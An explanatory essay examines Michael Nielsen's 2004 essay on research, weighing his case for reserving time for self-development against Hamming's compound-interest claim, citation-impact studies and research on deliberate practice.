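# Michael Nielsen on making self-development a deliberate part of research

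## The essay and its two parts of research

Michael Nielsen's *Principles of Effective Research* (2004) is a short essay on how a scientist becomes and stays good at research. Nielsen, then a theoretical physicist in Australia, divides research into self-development, in which researchers improve their own skills, knowledge and judgement, and creative research, in which they produce new ideas and tools. He thinks many researchers neglect self-development because the rewards for publishing come sooner, and that those who neglect it eventually stop improving.

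Nielsen was thirty when he wrote the essay, and already well known in quantum computing. In *changing fields*, Nielsen (2007) says he became interested in the subject in 1992, when only a handful of people worked on it, and started on it full time in 1995. With Isaac Chuang he wrote *Quantum Computation and Quantum Information*, which his employer, the University of Queensland, billed as the world's first graduate textbook on the subject (*UQ researcher co-authors world-first quantum computation textbook*, 2000). In 2007 he gave up a tenured post to work on open science, the effort to get scientists to share papers, data and code freely. He lost his salary and his professional identity, and in *Developing creative identity*, Nielsen (2026) says he needed almost twenty years to build a new one. He has since written about open science and, with Andy Matuschak, made *Quantum Country*, an online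 introduction to quantum computing that is also an experiment in helping readers remember what they read. He also wrote a free textbook on deep learning, which he took down in November 2026. In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen (2026) explains that he no longer wants to help train people for work he considers a danger to humanity. He is now a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a non-profit, according to his current website, *Michael Nielsen's notebook*, which still lists the 2004 essay.

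The essay began on a blog that Nielsen had set up alongside a weekly discussion group on how to do effective research in physics. On 8 July 2004 he announced an essay of about 10,000 words, which he planned to post in parts over the next couple of weeks and eventually posted in eleven. He also issued the full essay as a ten-page technical note at the University of Queensland, *Principles of effective research* (2004), dated 27 July. The technical note opens its discussion of self-development with a passage on changing one's habits, which is missing from the combined web page.

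The essay is best read as one successful physicist's testimony. Nielsen describes it as a letter to himself and others, with himself as the main audience, and says he published it partly to strengthen his own commitment. He warns that some of the advice may not transfer, explaining in a footnote that he led a small research group at a large university, had a permanent position and several colleagues with related interests, and would do no teaching for the next few years. (Three weeks before the first instalment, the University of Queensland had announced his Federation Fellowship, a government award worth around $235,000 a year for five years.) Few researchers of thirty have that much control over their time. When a reader from English studies wrote that the advice fitted her field too, he was surprised and replied that he'd had only theoretical physics, and to some extent mathematics, in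 mind. He also deliberately left out most of his sources, treating the piece as closer to a magazine article than to research.

Nielsen begins with life outside research. He says a researcher needs a real desire to do the work, but also needs health, family and fun, and he uses his own experience as a warning. He spent three years co-writing a technical book (presumably the quantum computing one), worked on almost nothing else for the last eighteen months, and believes that neglecting everything else made the book take longer. He then turns to personal habits. Researchers should take responsibility for their results instead of blaming grants or supervisors, form a vision of the researcher they would like to become, and work with discipline. Discipline depends on being honest about how one spends one's time, and he repeats a second-hand story about a researcher who timed himself with a stopwatch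 and found that he averaged half an hour of research a day. Nielsen discusses the two parts of research after this, and finishes with why people avoid important problems and how they might stop. In a preface to the tenth instalment, he says that an unplanned theme had emerged, the tension between the short term and the long term, and that he had come to think it lay behind many of the difficulties in research.

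### What falls on each side

Nielsen introduces self-development and creative research in the fifth instalment and goes straight on to the problem of balancing them, without explicitly defining either. But what he includes under each heading makes the meaning fairly clear. Self-development covers changing one's habits, building research strengths (largely by reading and learning new fields) and improving the place one works in. The creative process covers finding, posing and solving problems. So self-development is work that improves a researcher's own skills, knowledge and judgement, whether or not it yields a paper, and creative research is the production of new ideas, insights, tools and technologies for others to use. That list of products is Nielsen's own statement of what research is ultimately for, and "for others" comes from his insistence that researchers owe the wider community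 a contribution.

Nielsen's discussion of self-development deals with habits more than a reader might expect. He tells researchers to write down small goals for their own behaviour, such as starting work by 6:30 each morning for a week, to keep a record, and to compare it with the goals when the week is over. He likens this to gradient descent, a computer science algorithm that moves downhill, but what he describes is really hill climbing, which means making a small change and continuing in that direction if things improve. Starting work earlier counts as self-development if it makes someone a better researcher. Starting a seminar series also counts, though it fits the definition less well because it changes the researcher only by changing the department.

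Nielsen calls creative research an extension of self-development, and especially of a well-developed reading programme. He doesn't argue for this at length, but most of the reasoning appears in a later passage on what he calls spontaneous discovery. Many researchers pick one problem and work only on that. Nielsen says one of the most common ways he makes discoveries is by exploring near the edge of what anyone knows, adding to his range of skills, and noticing openings he wasn't looking for. Roughly, someone who keeps learning in one direction eventually gets past what other people have worked out, and what they learn after that is new research.

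Creative work also contributes to self-development, so Nielsen doubts that the two can be completely separated. Writing papers teaches a young researcher how to write and give talks, and the aim of producing something new should, in his view, guide what one chooses to learn.

A physicist who works through a statistics textbook unrelated to any current project is doing only self-development, since nobody else gets anything from it yet. Nielsen wants a plan of study to follow from research goals, including distant ones, so he would want the statistics to have at least some prospect of mattering later. He would probably also ask about the physicist's contract. He says someone who needs another job soon probably shouldn't spend all their time on a new subject with nothing visible to show for it.

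Now suppose the physicist learns the same statistics because a half-finished paper needs a better error analysis. By the definition this is self-development, but it's also a step in finishing the paper. People usually call this learning by doing, because the skill is a by-product of working on research projects. Nielsen doesn't object to it, and he tells researchers to spend some of their time on work that produces results quickly. But he complains that many people develop in no other way. They learn only what the next paper happens to need, and he thinks such haphazard learning is unlikely to prepare them for the most important problems.

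Lecture notes written around an unsolved problem are even harder to assign to just one part of research. Nielsen reports that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov approached big problems this way. The writer learns the surrounding material properly, and readers get a useful exposition, sometimes a whole book, even if nobody solves the problem. If the exposition is any good, the same afternoon's work belongs entirely to both parts of research, and its hours can't sensibly be divided between them.

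The distinction seems to separate the purposes of research, but its activities only roughly. A researcher can ask what they have learned to do in the past month and, separately, what they have given other people, and the answers may be very different. The distinction is much less useful for classifying hours of work, which will be awkward for anyone who wants to reserve time for self-development.

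### Losing the balance

Nielsen sees people go wrong in both directions. Those who concentrate on developing themselves may be brilliant and know a great deal, but they usually leave research early, because they've contributed too little to get jobs. He gives them one paragraph. His minimum for everyone is at least a few papers a year, even if some are small contributions on a relatively unimportant topic. (A few a year is a theorist's idea of a minimum. In a field where one experiment takes two years, it would be a punishing rate.)

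Nielsen gives most of his attention to the opposite failure, neglecting self-development in order to publish, which is easier to miss because the researcher looks successful. Someone who writes as many papers as possible, as quickly as possible, can collect jobs, grants and prizes, but Nielsen says they then stagnate. Deadlines make this worse, because people often put off learning something to get a paper out but rarely do the reverse. He accepts that publishing matters more early in a career, and that a long-term or permanent job leaves more room for self-development. Like others who had concentrated on publishing, he found the adjustment hard because it meant changing his sense of what was important.

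He offers no data for any of this and doesn't say how to recognise a plateau. The early exits might also have other causes, since people who dislike producing research may well retreat into reading. His own career fits the account only loosely. In David Zierler's oral history *Michael Nielsen* (2022), he recalls choosing problems pragmatically as a young researcher, with no guiding philosophy, and later moving to something more principled and long-term, which is the kind of shift the essay recommends. But the opportunistic years hardly look like stagnation. They included work with Chuang on how to determine quantum processes experimentally, and presumably helped earn him the secure position he held when he gave this advice. He was also in a new field with, as he says, a lot of low-hanging fruit. In an older field, the same approach might well have stopped producing results sooner.

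### Problem-solvers and problem-creators

Within creative research Nielsen describes two styles of work, and they call for different kinds of self-development. The problem-solver works intensively on well-posed technical problems, often ones the whole field already knows about. The problem-creator, a rarer type, asks an interesting new question, or poses an old one in a new way, or shows a simple connection that nobody had noticed, often in papers that are technically rather easy. Both are idealisations, and he says every researcher is to some extent both. (He noticed parallels with an essay by the mathematician Timothy Gowers on two cultures in mathematics. Gowers contrasts solving problems with building theories, so the match is only partial.)

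Problem-solvers can be fairly passive about where their problems come from. In Nielsen's description, they keep moving around until they find a problem that is well-posed or nearly so, that they can probably solve with the tools they have, and that meets some minimum standard of interest and difficulty. Then they solve it and publish. They have to work at their tools, and they need the knack of swapping a problem they are stuck on for a related one on which they can make progress, since he thinks holding on to a single formulation is one of the most common mistakes in research.

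The problem-creator needs a basic grounding in the techniques of a new area, and strong research taste, which is the ability to judge which problems are worth working on. Nielsen believes people can train this taste. They can ask why one area of science thrived while another died, and why ideas that looked promising failed. Occasionally they can survey a whole field, looking at the kinds of question its researchers tend to ask and the other fields it might connect to. They can also look for messes, such as tensor calculus, the mathematics behind general relativity, which physics textbooks explained badly for decades because physicists were slow to adopt the simpler modern definitions. Most people avoid a subject that is a mess, but he thinks they should see it as an opportunity. Finally, problem-creators need their own standards for what is interesting. Nielsen wants them to talk to colleagues,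 read history and notice what wins prizes, but a physicist who picks a problem because it might win a Nobel is relying on a committee's standards instead.

Physicists get plenty of training in the solver's skills and little in the creator's. Solvers also tend to get recognition sooner, because colleagues can tell fairly quickly that someone has solved a hard problem, whereas it may take years to find out whether a simple question has opened up a new line of enquiry. But creators arrive first in a new area, while its fundamental problems are still unsolved.

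All this encourages researchers to treat difficulty as a sign of importance, which Nielsen calls a myth. He grants that an elegant solution to a hard problem often contains important ideas, even when the problem didn't matter much. But he prefers to judge work by what it enables, the connections it reveals, and the new questions it raises, and an easy result can do well on all of those. For instance, the idea behind the scanning tunnelling microscope had been around for years before anyone seriously tried to build one, and the inventors did it on a small budget. Nielsen also says that David Deutsch and Richard Feynman created quantum computing by asking what a quantum mechanical computer could do and whether it would be faster than an ordinary one.

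Those examples were picked in hindsight because they succeeded. Plenty of simple questions presumably led nowhere, and nobody tells stories about them. The examples do show that important work needn't be hard. Nielsen's remarks on fashionable subfields better support the converse, that hard work needn't be important. People in these subfields answer the basic questions first, and after a few years the remaining problems may be technically complicated. Researchers stay anyway because it is comfortable to have a ready audience and a standard story about why the field matters. Younger researchers also stay for the chance to show off to people who can recommend them for jobs. The work in such a subfield has become harder and may well have become less important.

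Nielsen also admits that important problems tend to be harder. Once a field agrees that certain problems matter, people try them and soon solve the easy ones, so the famous problems that remain open are mostly hard. This doesn't mean that a hard problem chosen at random is likely to be important.

Nielsen has seen beginners burn out by insisting on problems that were both difficult and important. He compares them to a novice pole vaulter who sets the bar at five metres on the first day and so never fails at a height low enough to learn from. Experienced researchers who attempt nothing else drop out of circulation and lose the habit of success. He blames a certain "intellectual macho" among theorists, and recommends working on some little problems as well, partly for the fun of it. (He prefaced this last instalment with a warning to take it with a big grain of salt, having had less success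 with big problems than he would like.)

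## The argument for reserving time, and how well it holds

Nielsen never sets out his case for self-development as a single argument. The pieces are scattered through the essay, and together they come to something like this:

1. A researcher's ability can keep rising long after the first papers.
2. Learning by doing, on its own, leaves most people short of what major problems require.
3. Jobs, grants and deadlines favour output, so self-development loses out unless a researcher reserves time for it.
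4. The gain in ability eventually repays the lost output.

If all four are true, researchers who care about their long-run work should have protected time, meaning working hours reserved in advance for self-development. Nielsen says only that they should spend some time developing strengths that have no immediate benefit, and he doesn't say how much.

Nielsen supports the claim that ability keeps rising mostly by arguing against the opposite view. He says that nobody is born an effective researcher, and that people who can now publish lots of papers have no reason to suppose they have peaked. That's true, but they also have no reason to suppose they haven't, since a steady stream of papers is compatible with either.

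Nielsen raises his doubts about learning by doing when he asks why people avoid important problems. One reason he gives is lack of self-development. He thinks someone who stops at the level that produced their first paper is unlikely to solve anything major. He accepts that people whose learning is haphazard do improve, but he doubts that they improve enough, and he doesn't explain how he knows. Projects also teach things that private study doesn't. People find out which techniques they can't actually use, and referees and collaborators catch mistakes that a solitary reader might never notice.

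Another reason is what he calls the treadmill of small problems. The need to publish and win grants keeps people on unimportant work, and they find it hard to stop. He thinks most people should start with small problems and work up to larger ones as their abilities grow, and he points out that Andrew Wiles kept publishing other papers, at a low rate, while working on Fermat's Last Theorem. He objects only when people never move on to larger problems. Presumably the two reasons reinforce each other, since someone who takes on only what they can finish before the next grant application will learn only what those problems require.

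The premise about incentives is the easiest to believe. When a paper is due, co-authors are waiting for it, but nobody is waiting for its author to learn topology. Reserving time for study may not protect it, though, since someone who drops their reading whenever a paper is due may well drop a reserved Friday afternoon too. And incentives work against study only if its benefits are slow or hard to see. If it improved people's papers quickly and visibly, ambitious researchers would do it out of self-interest.

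The argument depends a lot on how much self-development improves later research. The closest Nielsen comes to evidence for this is a remark about new fields that combine two older ones. Researchers arrive from both sides, but in his experience virtually none of them systematically learn the other side's subject in any depth, and the few who do often get spectacular results. He thinks most people fail to do great research because they won't make this kind of effort.

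Nielsen had a good view of one such field, quantum computing, which joined physics to computer science. His claim is also plausible, because someone who knows both subjects can see problems that neither group would think to pose, and has few competitors. But he gives no names and no count, and people tend to notice successes. He probably wouldn't have noticed a physicist who spent two years on the theory of computation and then produced nothing of interest. People who take on a second subject may also be more capable, more motivated or more secure than those who don't, and might have done well anyway. And a young field still has easy problems available, so some of the success credited to depth may come from arriving early.

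All of this is experience and anecdote, which is fair enough in what he called an opinion piece.

### Compound interest

Richard Hamming, a mathematician who spent thirty years at Bell Labs, gave a reason to expect a large return. In *You and Your Research*, Hamming (1986) recalls asking his department head, Bode, how anyone Hamming's age could know as much as their colleague John Tukey. Bode replied that Hamming would be surprised how much he'd know if he had worked as hard as Tukey for as many years. Hamming took him to mean that knowledge and productivity are like compound interest. The more people know, the more they learn, and the more they learn, the more they can do. He claimed that if two people are equally able, the one who works 10% more will produce more than twice as much.

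Hamming declined to give a rate in the talk. In the 1996 book version of *You and Your Research*, he put it at "well over 6%" and said that one extra hour a day over a lifetime would much more than double a person's total output.

The arithmetic doesn't bear this out, at least on the simplest reading. Suppose that someone who works eight hours a day improves continuously at 6% a year, and that the rate of improvement is proportional to the hours worked. Over forty years, a ninth hour each day raises total output by about 38%. To double it, the eight-hour worker's rate would have to be about 14%, and that worker would end up some 270 times as productive as at the start. (Hamming's claim does better if he meant an extra hour of real thinking, and if most people's days contain as little of it as the man with the stopwatch found in his.)

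The remark also supports Nielsen less than it seems to. Hamming was talking about working longer, and he admitted he found the hours partly by neglecting his wife. Protected time takes hours away from projects, so it reduces output in a way that Hamming's extra hour doesn't. The remark gives no reason to favour study over project work, since both add to what a person knows. Hamming also warned that effort could be misapplied. Many of his friends at Bell Labs had worked as hard as he did, or harder, and achieved less.

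A simple model with invented numbers, which comes from neither Nielsen nor Hamming, makes the trade-off clearer. Suppose a researcher spends 10% of their working time on study, and this raises their skill by 5% a year, compounding continuously. Output is skill multiplied by the time left for projects. After *t* years the researcher produces at a rate of 0.9*e*^(0.05*t*), while a colleague who doesn't study and whose skill stays constant produces at a rate of 1. Over *T* years the researcher's total output is 18(*e*^(0.05*T*) − 1) and the colleague's is *T*.

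After two years the researcher who studies is about 5% behind. The shortfall is greatest just after that, at five or six weeks' work. The researcher catches up a little over four years in, and is about 17% ahead after ten. The early shortfall seems small, but it's badly timed for anyone on a two-year contract, who has to apply for the next job when it is near its greatest.

The result depends heavily on the assumed 5% gain. Each year, a tenth of the working year, or roughly five weeks, spent on study would have to make someone 5% more productive, on top of earlier gains. If the true figure is 2%, breaking even takes a little over ten years. At 1% it takes nearly twenty-one, which is a large part of a career.

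Comparing the researcher with a colleague whose skill stays flat also favors study too much, because almost everyone learns something from years of research. If the colleague improves by 3% a year from project work alone, and the researcher improves by 5% from study and projects together, the researcher needs almost ten years to catch up. If people learn as much from an hour of project work as from an hour of study, both improve at the same rate, and the one who reserved the time permanently produces 10% less. The benefit of reserving time therefore depends on how much more a researcher learns from study than from the work it displaces. That difference probably varies a great deal between people, and it should be greatest for someone who lacks a technique that their projects never force them to learn.

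### Whether researchers keep improving

Citation records offer some evidence on whether ability goes on rising. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least twenty years, counting the citations each paper had received ten years after publication. A physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to come anywhere in the sequence of their papers. The most successful physicists' average citations rose over time, but Sinatra and colleagues found the same rise after randomly shuffling the order of each person's papers. These physicists published more papers a year as they got older, which gave them more chances of a highly cited one and could explain the pattern without any increase in ability.

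Sinatra and colleagues then modelled a paper's citations as *Q* × *p*, where *Q* is specific to the scientist and *p* is the luck of the project, which varies in the same way for everyone. They calculated *Q* separately for the first and second halves of the work of 823 scientists with at least fifty papers each. For 95.1% of the scientists, the two values differed by no more than chance would produce, so most of them didn't get noticeably better at whatever *Q* measures.

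This counts against the premise that ability keeps rising, but less than it might. Nielsen thinks most researchers neglect self-development and plateau as a result, so he would expect *Q* to stay flat for many of them. Contradicting him would require showing that *Q* stays flat even in people who study a lot, and Sinatra and colleagues had no record of how anyone spent their time. In a fifty-paper career, the first half also covers twenty-five papers, so averaging over it would hide much of any improvement in the first five or ten. And everyone in the main sample had lasted twenty years, so the sample leaves out people who tried and failed to improve before they quit.

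Under the same model, scientists have good reason to want a higher *Q*. A scientist with a *Q* of about 1.2 who doubles their number of papers can expect only about seven more citations for their best paper. For a scientist with a *Q* of 10, the same doubling adds more than fifty. On these figures, publishing more papers is a poor way for most scientists to produce important work. But the study offers little evidence that anyone can raise their *Q*, and Sinatra and colleagues don't know what determines it.

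The differences between scientists may not come from ability at all. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, gets similar patterns from a simulation in which nobody has any talent. His scientists copy references from recent papers, and are more likely to copy a reference if its author already has many citations, so some authors gain more citations through reputation alone. With 1,000 simulated scientists writing 25 papers each, more than half the runs produced someone with at least three of the top 25 papers. If citations were random, that would happen about once in 500 runs. Simkin doesn't check whether each scientist's *Q* is stable between the two halves of a career, so he offers a rival explanation for the differences between people more than for the flat line in *Q*.

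He also gives a reason to distrust citations as a measure of what Nielsen cares about. Only 6 of the 22 winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, appeared on a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists. Wiles wasn't among them. (Citations do carry some information, since Simkin also found that Abel winners were far more likely than other mathematicians to be on the list.)

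Individual careers may also vary more than a constant *Q* suggests. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) argues that the model mainly captures differences between people and accounts less for changes in one person's impact. A career-long average can hide hot streaks, which are periods when someone's work does much better than their usual. But hot streaks end, so they don't show the lasting improvement that Nielsen's argument needs.

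### Practice and doing the job

Research on practice is more relevant to learning by doing and to how much study might help. Much of it goes back to a 1993 study of violinists by the psychologist Anders Ericsson and two colleagues. By the age of twenty, the best violinists had done more than 10,000 hours of what Ericsson called deliberate practice, and the least accomplished group about 4,600. In *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, Macnamara et al. (2014) combined 88 studies. They defined deliberate practice as structured activity created specifically to improve performance. The amount of practice accounted for 26% of the variation in performance in games, 21% in music and 18% in sports, but 4% in education and less than 1% in the professions.

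If research is like other professions, that is discouraging for anyone who hopes that study is worth the time. But the figure for professions comes from seven results covering 321 computer programmers, military pilots, football referees and insurance sellers, and no scientists. The percentages also describe differences between people, and a person can gain a lot from practice that explains none of those differences. If every violinist practised for exactly four hours a day, practice would not explain why some played better than others, yet all of them would play worse without it. Experiments that train some people and not others would measure the gain more directly, but Macnamara et al. excluded them.

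Their comparison of different kinds of task is more worrying. Practice accounted for 24% of the variation in performance in highly predictable activities, such as running, but only 4% in unpredictable ones, such as handling an aircraft emergency, and research is presumably closer to the unpredictable kind.

Ericsson thought this definition of deliberate practice was far too broad. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, Ericsson and Harwell (2019) reserve the term for individual training under a qualified teacher, who sets a goal and an exercise that gives immediate feedback, so that the student can try again and do better. They also accept a looser category, purposeful practice, in which people work alone on particular weaknesses. When they kept only the results that met their criteria, practice accounted for 29% of the variation in performance, or 61% after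 they corrected for unreliable measurement. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, their critics' later review of five meta-analyses, still concludes that practice matters but in most cases explains less than half of the variation.

Even the 61% figure gives little support for setting aside an afternoon to read. Ericsson and Harwell excluded the studies of students, partly because they didn't think anyone understood the structure of studying well enough to classify it. Their estimate therefore leaves out studying, the activity most like a researcher's self-development. A physicist working alone through a textbook has no teacher and may get very little feedback, while one working on a project can at least see when a result doesn't come out.

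Ericsson and Harwell give some support to the idea that learning by doing isn't enough. They class simply doing one's job, as demands arise, as "naïve practice", and contrast it with work aimed at improving something in particular. They also describe a comparison of expert pianists in which the older ones, aged 52 to 68, had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours and the young ones for 17,927, but the older pianists played no better on the tests. Ageing may have cancelled out some of their gains, but Ericsson and Harwell put more weight on what happened after the pianists graduated. They had concerts to give and pupils to teach, so they practised less, and much of their remaining practice only maintained what they could already do.

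The tens of thousands of hours of solitary practice brought no visible advantage, even though they were already separate from the concerts and the teaching. So while the example closely fits Nielsen's concern that professional obligations crowd out improvement, setting time apart evidently isn't enough if people spend it on things they can already do.

None of these studies compares researchers who reserve time for study with similar researchers who don't. A proper test would give a randomly chosen group of researchers a protected half-day each week and judge everyone's work by a better measure than citations. It would also have to run for many years. With the invented figures used earlier, the group with the protected half-day would still be behind after four years, even though study was helping them exactly as Nielsen hoped.

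## How Nielsen and Hamming would use the time

Nielsen never says how much time a researcher should reserve. He comes closest in the comments under the essay, where a reader asked about scientists in industry, who have to justify their time by the minute and end up in something like Brownian motion. Nielsen replied that he sometimes felt the same pressures in academia. He found it useful to schedule half an hour or an hour a day (two and a half to five hours over five days) to work unhurriedly on one thing he believed was truly important, with no phone, email or web.

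Half an hour a day was all the research that a friend of one of Nielsen's colleagues found he did when he timed himself with a stopwatch. He was shocked by how little remained after he subtracted interruptions, email, phone calls, fruitless meetings and chats with friends. Nielsen wouldn't be surprised if this were typical. But he doesn't name the man or say what counted as research, such as whether thinking about a problem in a meeting did, so the story is a poor guide to averages. Anyone can repeat the measurement for a week.

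### A plan for what to learn

Nielsen starts with a plan of study, which should follow from research goals and combine short-term and long-term benefits. He expects researchers to revise the larger vision behind the plan often, but only after careful thought.

Nielsen wants the plan to produce an unusual combination of abilities, because someone who has one can do things that better specialists can't. He had argued for this the year before in *Extreme thinking* (Nielsen, 2003), a talk at a conference on learning. He says there that people need to balance learning what everyone in their field knows, developing abilities their colleagues lack, and contributing something of their own. Schools and universities teach the shared knowledge. Nielsen says he had often gone straight from learning it to trying to contribute, which is frustrating because a person who knows only what their colleagues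 know has little to add.

Unusual combinations of subjects are easy to acquire, though. A physicist could get one by learning Old Norse. Choosing a useful combination therefore depends mostly on Nielsen's requirement that research goals guide the plan, and he offers no method for telling a promising pair of subjects from a merely odd one.

Nielsen also explains in the talk why he values a long-term vision. A fast eight-year-old can score goals by outrunning the other children, and may never learn the rest of football. Nielsen saw researchers do something similar when the Australian Research Council reserved a third of its 2002 funding for four priority areas. He heard informally that the share of applications in those areas rose from about 10% to nearly 40% in a year. Some applicants probably just relabelled their existing work, but he took the rise as a sign that people without their own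 long-term vision mostly follow short-term rewards.

### Reading a field and remembering it

Nielsen admits that he tends to feel he must understand a field more or less completely. He thinks this is a mistake, since only a tiny number of papers in any field are really worth reading. A newcomer is almost certainly better off reading the ten most important papers deeply than skimming the top five hundred. To keep up with a field they already know, researchers should skim a great deal to see what people have found and what problems they are thinking about. They should then pick a dozen or so papers a year to read deeply, in addition to what they read for their current project.

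A newcomer usually doesn't know which ten papers matter. In *Augmenting Long-term Memory*, Nielsen (2018) describes dealing with this by starting with one important paper, ideally the one that got him interested, and going on to read the best five to ten thoroughly. In between, he gives tens of lesser papers 10 to 60 minutes each, partly to find out which are important and partly to learn what routine progress looks like. So he skims more in a new field than his remark about the five hundred papers suggests.

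Nielsen's longest example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history. He had offered *Quanta Magazine* an article about it. He knew a fair amount about neural networks but nothing about Go or many of the ideas AlphaGo took from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward.

Nielsen first made five or six quick passes over the 2016 AlphaGo paper, picking up whatever was easy, such as the size of a Go board. He skipped anything hard, and each time there was less to skip. Then he read the paper thoroughly, twice. Along the way, and while writing his article, he put several hundred questions into Anki, a flashcard program. This took a few days' work over a few weeks. A year or so later, having thought little about the subject since, he found he could get a pretty good understanding of DeepMind's follow-up papers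 in less than an hour.

Anki uses spaced repetition. Each time the user answers a card correctly, the gap before the next review gets longer, from one day to two, then six, then two weeks, and a wrong answer resets it. Nielsen takes about eight seconds to review a card, and he estimates that remembering one for twenty years will take him four to seven minutes. Reviewing an ordinary flashcard every week for that long would take more than two hours, though that schedule is unrealistic. He had made a little over 10,000 cards in two and a half years, and kept up with them in 15 to 20 minutes a day, often while walking to get coffee or waiting in a queue.

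Nielsen says this isn't a controlled study. He doesn't know how well he would have done with ordinary notes, and follow-up papers tend to be easier for anyone who has worked through the original. He had also already written a book on neural networks. But his account gives a rough estimate of how long deep reading takes, which the 2004 essay doesn't. An experienced scientist needed several days for one key paper in a partly unfamiliar field.

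In 2004 Nielsen wanted researchers to spend some time on strengths with no immediate use. His later experience with Anki complicates that advice. By 2018 he had found that Anki worked much better in support of a creative project, and that when he tried to stockpile knowledge for later, he wrote lifeless questions he couldn't care about. In *How I use memory systems*, Nielsen (2023) treats it as a warning sign to think that one "should" be interested in a subject. Andy Matuschak, his collaborator on *Quantum Country*, similarly argues in *How Might We Learn?* that doing the real thing should come first, but that people often also need explicit practice and help with remembering.

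Separate study can still be useful. Nielsen learned reinforcement learning because of an article, but in a way that would outlast it. For him, at least, time set aside for learning seems to work best when it is tied to a project.

### Making other people expect it

Researchers feel little immediate pressure to do good research. Nielsen points out that a coach is likely to complain if a professional athlete stays out late and sleeps in, but nobody minds if a researcher does. He recommends becoming accountable to other people, for instance by taking on students or collaborating with colleagues.

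Nielsen had tried something more ambitious himself. When he wanted to learn a new subfield, he would invite people to an informal course on it, which he taught. In *Extreme thinking* he says that the most effective way to change one's behaviour is to change one's social role, and people who have to teach something pay closer attention when they learn it. He admired Benjamin Franklin, who at 21 founded a small society for self-improvement and chose its discussion questions partly to improve himself. Nielsen's first few courses were "pretty dreadful". Unlike a university class, the participants had no obligation to keep coming, and he needed several years to learn how to run such a group.

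Nielsen also gives social pressure as his reason for improving the place one works in. Departments press people to teach, sit on committees and write references, but seldom to do great research. Anyone can start a reading group or organise a small workshop, and he says students in particular underestimate how much they can change. Once a seminar is going well, it will probably continue without much help from its founder. Nielsen has known undergraduates who did so much for their departments that they influenced the shrewder senior staff about as much as other senior staff did.

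The instalment on personal change, which the combined web page leaves out, has the most practical instructions in the essay and deals more with what people can do alone. Besides the written goals and the weekly check, Nielsen suggests that researchers see themselves as both player and coach, with the coach insisting on the hard choices that the player would avoid. He calls the process "surefire", but then describes how his own good habits fall away after a conference or a holiday. He advises people to expect this and to put in the same effort as the first time, which he admits he is often too impatient to do. A habit that a week away can undo probably needs some support from other people.

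Nielsen was still thinking about the coach in 2026. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that when students hadn't solved the problem they had planned to work on that week, he sometimes asked them whether they'd have made the same effort with a million dollars at stake. He asked himself the same question, and the answer was invariably no.

### Fear of failure

Some people who could attack an important problem avoid it because they are afraid of failing. Nielsen asks readers to imagine how Andrew Wiles would have felt if he had worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for several decades without finding a proof. Kolmogorov's lectures offered a way around this fear, since the seminars and notes were worth having even if he never solved the problem or somebody else solved it first.

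Nielsen turns this into a way of committing to a problem gradually. A researcher prepares one lecture on it. If that is enjoyable and brings some insight, they prepare a few more, then perhaps write a review, and by then they may be close to a real contribution. This fits his advice to work up from small problems. The method is better for morale than for career security, though, since someone on a short contract probably gets much less credit for lecture notes than for papers.

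He also passes on Feynman's trick of starting on a problem by trying to convince himself that he had some odd insight into it that nobody else was likely to have. Feynman was often wrong, but the belief got him started. The trick is in some tension with Nielsen's insistence on being honest with oneself, although overrating an idea for a few weeks presumably does less harm than overestimating how much one works.

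### Hamming's Fridays

In his essay, Nielsen recommends that researchers, especially would-be problem-creators, set aside time to think about where the important problems are. He mentions the weekly time that Hamming kept for "Great Thoughts".

Hamming described this in his 1986 talk to about 200 people at the research company Bellcore. He wanted to explain why so few scientists make significant contributions. His interest in the question began at Los Alamos, where he kept the computing machines running so that the physicists could get on with physics. He saw Feynman, Fermi and Oppenheimer up close and envied them. He spent much of his later career asking scientists how they had come to do what they did, and reading biographies.

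From Friday lunchtime onwards Hamming would discuss only large questions, such as how computers would change science and what part they would play at AT&T, the parent company of Bell Labs. He counted this as 10% of his working time. He had noticed that he believed the important work lay in one direction and was spending all week going in another, which he thought was foolish. At the time, nine in ten experiments took place in the laboratory and one in ten on a computer, and he told the vice presidents that the proportions would reverse. (He didn't guard the time as strictly as Nielsen guarded his hour. In the book version, Hamming says he still answered the telephone and signed letters.)

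Hamming considers a problem important only if someone has a reasonable way to attack it. Time travel, teleportation and antigravity would have enormous consequences, but nobody at Bell Labs worked on them while he was there, because nobody knew how to begin. He says most great scientists keep between ten and twenty important problems in mind and drop everything else when they see a possible way to attack one. This makes Friday afternoons useful, because a new technique is much more valuable to someone who already has a problem it might solve.

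Hamming could be tactless about this. At lunch he asked a table of chemists what the important problems in their field were, then which important problems they were working on, and eventually why they were at Bell Labs if their work was neither important nor likely to lead to anything important. They stopped welcoming him. Months later one of them, Dave McCall, told him he had thought about the question all summer and found it worthwhile, though he hadn't changed his research. McCall went on to head the department and became a member of the National Academy of Engineering. Hamming never heard of the others again. But if McCall kept the same research, his success is hard to credit to a better choice of problem.

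Hamming also noticed that people who worked with their office doors closed got more done at first, but ten years later seemed to be working on slightly the wrong things. People with open doors put up with interruptions but picked up clues about what mattered. He admits he can't prove the cause, since a closed door may only be a symptom of a closed mind. Nielsen's uninterrupted hour is compatible with this if the researcher opens the door again afterwards.

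### Where they disagree

Hamming explains great work mostly by the choice of problem and by drive, while Nielsen treats growth as a separate task. Hamming also wanted people to keep growing. He recommended a significant change of field about every seven years, and he stopped reading papers on error-correcting codes, the subject he is best known for, to force himself into something new. But he had no plan of study comparable to Nielsen's, and he was suspicious of too much reading. He recalled a very clever colleague who was always in the library and could supply references on anything, and he had predicted that no effect would ever be named after the man. Hamming advised getting a problem reasonably clear and thinking it through before looking at anybody else's answer. Nielsen would also cut down the colleague's reading list, but he thinks good research often grows out of reading.

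Hamming and Nielsen also give different advice about attention. Hamming says that people with a really important problem should let nothing else take the centre of their attention, so that their subconscious has nothing else to work on. Nielsen wants them to keep working on some smaller problems and to keep learning. Hamming would let a physicist in the middle of a promising attack on a problem cancel her reading hour, but Nielsen probably wouldn't.

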